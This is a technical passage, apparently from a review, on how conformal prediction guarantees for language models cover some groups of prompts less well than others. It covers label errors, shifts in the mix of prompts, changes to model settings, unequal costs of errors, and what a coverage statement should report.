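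A gap can also arise partly because some questions have no correct candidate, which no threshold can fix. Ye and colleagues had at most two candidate captions per image, and returning every candidate covered 95.6% of the worst group. At least 1.4 points of that group's 11.8-point gap therefore came from a lack of correct candidates. The rest came from the threshold, which rejected captions that would have counted as correct.

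### Labels that are less reliable for obscure people

The biography studies rely on an automatic checker to judge each claim. If the checker rejects true claims because a short Wikipedia article omits them, there can be an apparent coverage gap even if the model and the filter work equally well for every biography subject.

Suppose 80% of biographies are about well-known people and 20% are about obscure people. Every filtered biography has five claims, and the promise is that all of them are true. The checker never accepts a false claim, but it wrongly rejects 1% of true claims about well-known people and 5% of those about obscure people. If these mistakes are independent and true coverage is c, measured coverage is

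c × (1 − r)⁵,

where r is the rate of wrong rejections. Calibration uses the same faulty labels, so it sets measured coverage, rather than true coverage, to 90% overall. If true coverage is the same for both groups, it must then be 98.3%.

| | Well-known people | Obscure people |
|---|---|---|
| True claims wrongly rejected | 1% | 5% |
| True coverage | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Measured coverage | 93.5% | 76.1% |

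The study would report a 14-point gap for obscure people, although their true coverage was eight points above the target. Separate thresholds would appear to solve the problem, but they would do so by deleting more true claims about obscure people.

Allowing some false claims makes the result less sensitive to these mistakes. If a biography has 20 true claims and each has a 5% chance of being wrongly rejected, there is a 64% chance of at least one wrong rejection but only a 1.6% chance of four or more. Cherian and colleagues' main experiment, which allowed three false claims, is therefore better protected than tests that allowed none. The protection is weaker for biographies that already contain two or three false claims, because one or two wrong labels are then enough to cause a failure.

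Checkers also make the opposite mistake of accepting false claims, as when Llama 2 accepted the claim that Anaximander's work survives. Accepting false claims about obscure people would make coverage for that group look too high and hide a real gap. The net effect depends on which mistake is more common in each group.

Liu and Wu justify automatic checking by citing Min and co-authors' evidence that it is a good substitute for human labels. That evidence is only indirectly relevant to Liu and Wu's results. Min and co-authors used ChatGPT and the original 7B LLaMA as checkers, while Liu and Wu used Llama 2 7B Chat. FActScore also measures a model's overall factual accuracy, so true claims marked false and false claims marked true can cancel out. These errors cancel out less reliably in conformal prediction, where one wrong label can change whether a whole biography counts as a success.

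Neither biography study appears to report its checker's error rate separately for obscure and well-known people. Human checks in the study by Rubashevskii and colleagues found that GPT-4o had marked some true claims false. Testoni and Calixto gave a small model a much easier task than judging a biographical claim against a short article. It had to work out which option an answer had chosen when the format was unclear, and it agreed with people in 92% of 100 cases. Only 5% to 6% of answers needed this step, so the model would have mislabelled about one answer in 200 overall.

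To test this directly, researchers could check a few hundred claims about people in the lowest and highest page-view bands against sources beyond Wikipedia, then compare the two bands' error rates. Claims that no source supports or contradicts would need their own category, since they could be true or false.

Label errors are unlikely to explain all the gaps in the table. The largest gap is on grade-school mathematics problems, which have definite answers that do not depend on the length of an article. Exam answer keys do not depend on article length either, although they can be wrong. All ten of Testoni and Calixto's main models scored between 27% and 35% on speech-language pathology questions, where guessing would give 25%. The subject may be unusually hard, but a faulty answer key would produce the same pattern.

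Translated tests have a related weakness, because the label comes from the original English request. If a translation changes the meaning, the model can answer the translated request correctly and still be marked wrong. Poor translations in less-resourced languages would then look like undercoverage.

### Whether newer models have the same gaps

GPT-6 Luna is the only 2026 model in the table, and it is not one of the strongest. Its results show that some languages may still be undercovered, but they provide little evidence about obscure people or long answers. Testoni and Calixto also tested GPT-4.1 and two smaller OpenAI models but did not apply conformal prediction to them.

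The accuracy of recent models still varies widely, at least between languages. Yao and colleagues tested three commercial decision models on 622 requests written by speakers of 16 African languages and on human translations of the same requests into English.

| Model | Accuracy on the original requests | Accuracy on the English translations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 67% | 86% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 53% | 88% |
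| Perplexity Decider | 69% | 89% |

These figures measure accuracy across languages, not conformal coverage for little-known people. They show that a recent model can still be much less accurate for some groups than for others. Rerunning the biography experiment with a current model would give more direct evidence about little-known people.

Higher accuracy would not necessarily remove the coverage gap and could even widen it. If a new model's unfiltered biographies were entirely correct for 97% of well-known people and 70% of obscure people, with the same 80/20 mix as before, 91.6% of all its biographies would need no filtering. That exceeds a 90% target, so the calibrated filter would remove nothing and coverage for obscure people would be 70%. An older, less accurate model would have needed a filter, which might also have removed many of the errors about obscure people, leaving a smaller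 gap.

If the shares rose further, to 99% and 92%, both groups would be above the 90% target without any filtering, which would close the gap. But developers may set a higher target for a better model. At a 97% target, the filter would still be off, because 97.6% of all biographies would be correct. Biographies of obscure people would then have an error rate of 8%, while the guarantee permits 3%.

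Prediction sets can have a similar problem. In the mathematics results, the top-rated answers alone would have exceeded a 90% target, but the single threshold excluded many correct answers to the hardest problems.

Newer models also make old labels less reliable. Liu and Wu's checker used a copy of Wikipedia from April 2023, so it would probably reject a current model's true claims about later events. A new test would need up-to-date references as well as a new calibration set. Otherwise, a model could appear to make more mistakes because it states true facts about someone that are missing from the reference article.

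## What the gaps mean for a deployed guarantee

A provider whose system has a 90% marginal guarantee can truthfully say that about 90% of its outputs will meet the guarantee, averaged over prompts like those in the calibration set. A user with one question will probably take this to mean that the answer has a 90% chance of being right. That reading is correct only if the user's kind of question has 90% coverage. Someone who sent only Somali articles to the pooled news classifier would have got about 77.5% coverage, however many articles they sent.

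Researchers make this mistake too. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, cite published work that calls ordinary split conformal prediction a "personalized" or "individualized" measure of uncertainty. They compare this to a common misreading of 95% confidence intervals, in which people mistake a procedure's long-run success rate for the probability that one particular interval is right.

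Users also tend to have information that an average rate doesn't reflect. Hullman and colleagues use the example of a doctor who has information about a patient that the model lacks to explain that a probability can be accurate given the model's inputs and still mislead someone who knows more. Similarly, a person asking about a rare disease usually knows that it is rare, so the rate that matters to them is the one for rare diseases. The form of the output also matters, since one-option sets in the medical exams were right less often than the target rate.

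### How a different mix changes the rate

Average coverage also depends on what people ask. If each group's share of questions changes but coverage within each group stays the same, the new average can be calculated by putting the new shares into the same weighted sum.

In the GSM8K test by Ye and colleagues, a single threshold covered 95.1% of all problems but only 79.9% of the hardest fifth. The other four fifths must therefore have averaged

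(95.1 − 0.2 × 79.9) / 0.8 ≈ 98.9%.

If the hardest kind of problem doubled its share to 40%, overall coverage would be

0.4 × 79.9 + 0.6 × 98.9 ≈ 91.3%.

| Share of the hardest kind of problem | Overall coverage | Failures per 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 11 |
| 20% (as calibrated) | 95.1% | 49 |
| 40% | 91.3% | 87 |
| 60% | 87.5% | 125 |
| 100% | 79.9% | 201 |

These figures are approximate. The 79.9% is an average of the lowest group coverage in each random split, so it slightly underestimates the coverage of any fixed group, and the true losses would be slightly smaller. The calculation also assumes that the problems within each fifth stay the same.

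Even when nobody has measured group coverage, the error rate can rise to at most ρ × α if no kind of prompt becomes more than ρ times as common as it was in calibration. Doubling the share of prompts from the hardest fifth makes ρ 2, so the 4.9% error rate could rise to at most 9.8%. The calculation above gives 8.7%. *COFT* (2026), a study of fairer reasoning in language models, tested this limit with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B and a 90% target. Coverage was 91% on prompts like those in calibration, 88% after a change of style and 87% after a change of topic. For these two changes, ρ was estimated at 1.3 and 1.4, so coverage should have been at least 87% and 86%.

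Small changes in the mix of prompts may therefore lower coverage by only a few points. But the limit gives no protection for a kind of prompt missing from the calibration set, because its share has grown from zero, which makes ρ infinite.

Equal group coverage removes this risk, because if every group has 90% coverage, any mix of those groups does too. The protection fails if the prompts within a group change, as they did for Moroccan Arabic tweets.

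### Tests with changing prompts

*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how claim filtering performs when the prompts change after calibration. In two of the three tests, the prompts came from existing datasets in proportions that changed in four patterns: a steady drift, a smooth wave, regular switching and random switching. Each test ran for 2,000 prompts, with five repeats. The third test used real conversations in their original order. The table shows the results for a single threshold with a 90% target.

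| Test | What changed | Coverage | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA, medical questions | Longer answers became more common | 81–83% | 91% |
| WikiData, biographies | People with fewer page views became more common | 88% | 78% |
| WildChat+, real user prompts | Prompts came from a later period | Below 90% most of the time (plotted only) | Plotted only |

The shortfall of seven to nine points on medical questions is several times the standard deviation between repeats, which was about two points. The two-point shortfall on biographies is less striking, but it is in the direction one would expect from the earlier page-view experiment.

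The medical filter kept far more text than Cherian and colleagues' filters, which kept 24% to 39% of claims at the same target. The two experiments probably used different scores or standards of success, so a stricter filter may fall short by a different amount.

WildChat+ is the most realistic of the three tests. Hu, Zhang and colleagues took prompts that people had sent to a chatbot, kept those that Wikipedia could help answer, and labelled a random sample of 1,450. They calibrated on the earlier half and tested on the later half. Topics rose and fell in popularity over the period, so a provider cannot assume that the mix of prompts in an ordinary chat service will stay the same. Each point in the coverage plot averages about 100 prompts, so its standard error is about three percentage points. A single dip could therefore be noise, but coverage stayed below the target for most of the test,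 which is better evidence of undercoverage.

The paper's own method gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble recent prompts. It brought coverage to between 89% and 90% in the two simulated tests but kept fewer claims, about 72% for medical questions and 75% for biographies.

With the varying threshold from Cherian and colleagues, coverage was 94% to 95% on medical questions but about 72% on biographies. Only 36% to 40% of claims were kept on the medical questions. The biography result is surprising because a threshold that already depends on page views should still work fairly well when the mix of page views changes. It may reflect a problem with how the threshold was fitted, so it is weak evidence against varying thresholds in general.

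### Changes in the answers and the model's settings

Coverage can also fall when the answers change, even if the questions stay the same. Chen and colleagues tested claim filtering on models that received a reference text with each question. In one experiment, they calibrated the filter on 50 examples that GPT-4 had written and people had labelled, then applied it to answers from much smaller models. At high targets, the share of answers without false claims often fell below the target, especially on competition mathematics. Calibrating on 50 questions answered by the same small model worked better. With so few calibration examples, coverage has a standard deviation of about four percentage points at a 90% target, so small shortfalls could be due to chance.

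They then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with distractors, plausible false claims written by another model. The filter had been calibrated on answers without distractors, and coverage dropped sharply. A hypothetical example shows why. If an answer would otherwise succeed 90% of the time, and the filter misses each planted false claim 30% of the time, one planted claim lowers the success rate to about 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, and two lower it to about 44%.

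When Chen and colleagues put too few distractors in the calibration set, coverage stayed well below the target. Giving the calibration answers the same share of distractors as in the test answers restored coverage, but many more answers were empty. A provider would also need to know in advance how common distractors will be. These experiments are stress tests, so they don't show how often a deployed system would meet such a large change.

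Even routine engineering changes can break a guarantee. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models under 12 combinations of temperature and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. On MMLU-Pro with a 90% target, average coverage was 90.2% when they calibrated and tested under the same low-temperature setting. It fell to 63.9%, with a worst case of 50.8%, when they calibrated under the other 11 settings and tested under that one.

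A lower temperature makes a model's probabilities more extreme. Suppose three options have probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, and the calibrated cutoff keeps any option with at least 20%. Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to about 81%, 14% and 5%, so the second option drops out of the set. If that option was correct, the set no longer contains the answer, although neither the question nor the trained model has changed. The effect varied widely between models and datasets, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target.

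### When average coverage is enough

Average coverage is a reasonable measure if the provider cares only about the total harm from errors and every error does the same harm. Let group k have share p_k, error rate e_k and cost per error L_k. The expected cost per prompt is

p₁e₁L₁ + p₂e₂L₂ + … + p_K e_K L_K.

If every error causes the same loss L, the average loss per question is L times the overall error rate, regardless of which groups the errors fall on. A trivia game with a steady audience comes close to this case. Setting one threshold also takes far fewer labeled examples than setting separate thresholds for 20 languages or subjects.

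A single probability cutoff also gives the lowest error rate for a given average set size, as Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*. This assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so the case for a single threshold is weakest where coverage gaps come from poor scores.

The argument also holds only if the mix of questions is stable, which the WildChat+ results make doubtful for a general chat service. The argument is stronger for a narrow tool whose users ask much the same questions each month, or for a provider that recalibrates often.

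The effect of a gap also depends on whether the same people are always in the undercovered group. If everyone asks a similar mix of easy and hard trivia questions, each person gets roughly the average rate over time, even if hard questions are badly undercovered. But most people use the same one or two languages every time. Out of 100 articles in each language, the pooled news classifier would miss the correct topic for about 23 in Somali and four in Nigerian Pidgin, so very few users of either language would get the average rate, even though that average is accurate.

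### When errors cost more in some groups

Unequal costs can make two systems with the same average coverage very different. In the earlier example, 900 easy prompts had 94% coverage and 100 hard ones had 54%, which produced 54 and 46 failures. A system with 90% coverage in both groups would have 90 and 10. If a failure on a hard prompt does ten times as much harm, the total costs are

uneven coverage: 54 + 10 × 46 = 514

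even coverage: 90 + 10 × 10 = 190.

Hullman and colleagues describe interviews in which clinicians said they would use prediction sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. The worst failure for this use is a set that omits such a condition when the patient has it. Average coverage of 90% over all medical questions is a poor guide to how often this happens, particularly if the condition is rare.

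High stakes are a reason to set each group's coverage target by the harm its errors cause, rather than to give every group equal coverage. The targets will be equal only if the harms are similar. If errors about one group of patients are ten times as harmful as errors about others, the provider may want 98% coverage for that group and be content with 90% for everyone else.

The advertised rate influences how much people check a language model's answers, even if the provider gives the sound advice that nobody should rely on the model alone for serious decisions. A user who expects one error in ten may check less carefully than one who expects one in four.

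### Whether equal coverage helps the undercovered group

Equal coverage has drawbacks for the group it is meant to protect. Biographies of little-read people lost more text under a stricter threshold, and prediction sets in some languages became too large to use easily. One could therefore object that equal coverage replaces a useful but less reliable answer with a shorter or vaguer one, or with none.

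The best evidence for this objection comes from randomised trials with 600 people. Cresswell and colleagues asked them to identify people's occupations from photographs or short biographies, or emotions from recorded speech. Each person answered 50 questions on one task, either unaided or with one of three kinds of prediction set. The table compares sets from a single threshold with sets from separate thresholds, at a 90% target.

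| Task and groups | Largest coverage difference between groups, single and separate | Largest difference in average set size | Largest ratio between groups' benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, four age groups | 11.4 and 2.6 points | 0.75 and 3.16 labels | 1.26 and 1.51 |
| Biographies, women and men | 2.7 and 0.0 points | 0.03 and 0.43 labels | 1.12 and 1.33 |
| Speech, women and men | 3.9 and 0.6 points | 0.07 and 0.71 labels | 1.01 and 1.28 |

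A group's benefit is the odds of a correct answer with the sets divided by the odds without them. A ratio of 1 in the last column would mean every group benefited equally. In all three tasks, separate thresholds made coverage more equal but benefits less equal, because harder groups got larger sets, which helped people less.

On biographies, the sets from a single threshold multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.46 for women and 1.63 for men. With separate thresholds, the figures were 1.91 for women and 1.44 for men. *Beyond Procedure* had found men undercovered on the same kind of biographies, so raising their coverage apparently made the sets less helpful for them.

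The pattern across tasks is more convincing than the figures for any one group, many of which were not statistically significant. *Beyond Procedure* repeated the comparison with language models in place of the human participants and found effects in the same direction in all three tasks, though their magnitudes often differed. For speech, the benefits differed by up to 79% with separate thresholds, compared with 28% in the human trials. The paper recommends measuring both coverage and the effect on decisions, and aiming for similar set sizes.

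How much a coverage gap matters depends on how people use the prediction set. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares two simulated users, an expert who recognises the right answer whenever it is in the set and a guesser who picks from the set at random. Most people are somewhere in between. The expert's success depends only on coverage, while the guesser also does better with fewer options. If a stricter guarantee raises a group's coverage from 80% to 90% by expanding every set from two options to three, the expert's success rate rises from 80% to 90%, but the guesser's falls from 40% to 30%.

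In the trials, participants chose from a short list of labels, so the results are only indirect evidence about filtered text. The filter also deletes true claims, so a reader who can check each claim may prefer a longer biography with a few errors. A shorter biography is more useful to readers who cannot check the claims.

The objection is a good reason not to equalise coverage automatically, but it doesn't justify advertising 90% coverage to a group that gets 78%. A provider could keep the more useful output and state the lower rate, much as Cherian and colleagues' method keeps most of the text and attaches a lower probability. A provider could also offer both versions, or develop better scores and draw more samples for the groups that need them.

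### What a coverage statement should report

A useful statement would let people find the rate for their own kind of prompt and see what the system gives up to achieve it. The table shows what such a statement could include, using the African news classifier with a single threshold as an example.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| What counts as success | The prediction set contains the article's correct topic |
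| Prompt mix | News articles in 16 languages, with the share of each |
| Target and overall coverage | 90% and 90.2% |
| Coverage in each group, with an interval | Somali: 77.5%, probably between 74% and 81% |
| Set size, or retention for filtered text | Average number of topics in the set for each language |
| Abstentions | Passed to a person: 9.5% of Somali articles, 6.6% overall |
| Accuracy when the system gives one answer | Somali: 79.5% |
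| Calibration date and system settings | Month of calibration, model version, temperature and quantization |

The intervals need enough test prompts to be informative. At 90% coverage, a 95% interval of plus or minus five percentage points requires about 140 independent prompts per group, and plus or minus three points requires about 380. For 20 groups, the narrower interval would require roughly 7,700 labelled prompts. A provider that cannot label that many could test fewer groups, chosen by the likely harm from errors, and list the others as unmeasured. Reporting only the group with the lowest coverage would be less useful, since most users belong to other groups.

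Abstentions and empty answers need their own line, since they raise coverage in some systems and lower it in others.

Customers can also use group figures to estimate coverage for a different mix of prompts. A hospital that expects 40% of its questions to come from the hardest group could repeat the GSM8K calculation with its own mix. The estimate would be reliable only if the hospital's questions resembled the provider's within each group, so the hospital should still label a sample of its own questions.

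The date matters because prompts and systems change. Doula and Mühlhäuser recommend treating inference settings as part of any conformal evaluation. Their results suggest that a provider should recalibrate after changing the temperature or quantization, even if the model is the same. Providers can track changes in the languages and topics of prompts without labelling any answers. If a poorly covered group grows, they can estimate the new overall rate straight away from the published group figures, then label answers to recent prompts to check it.
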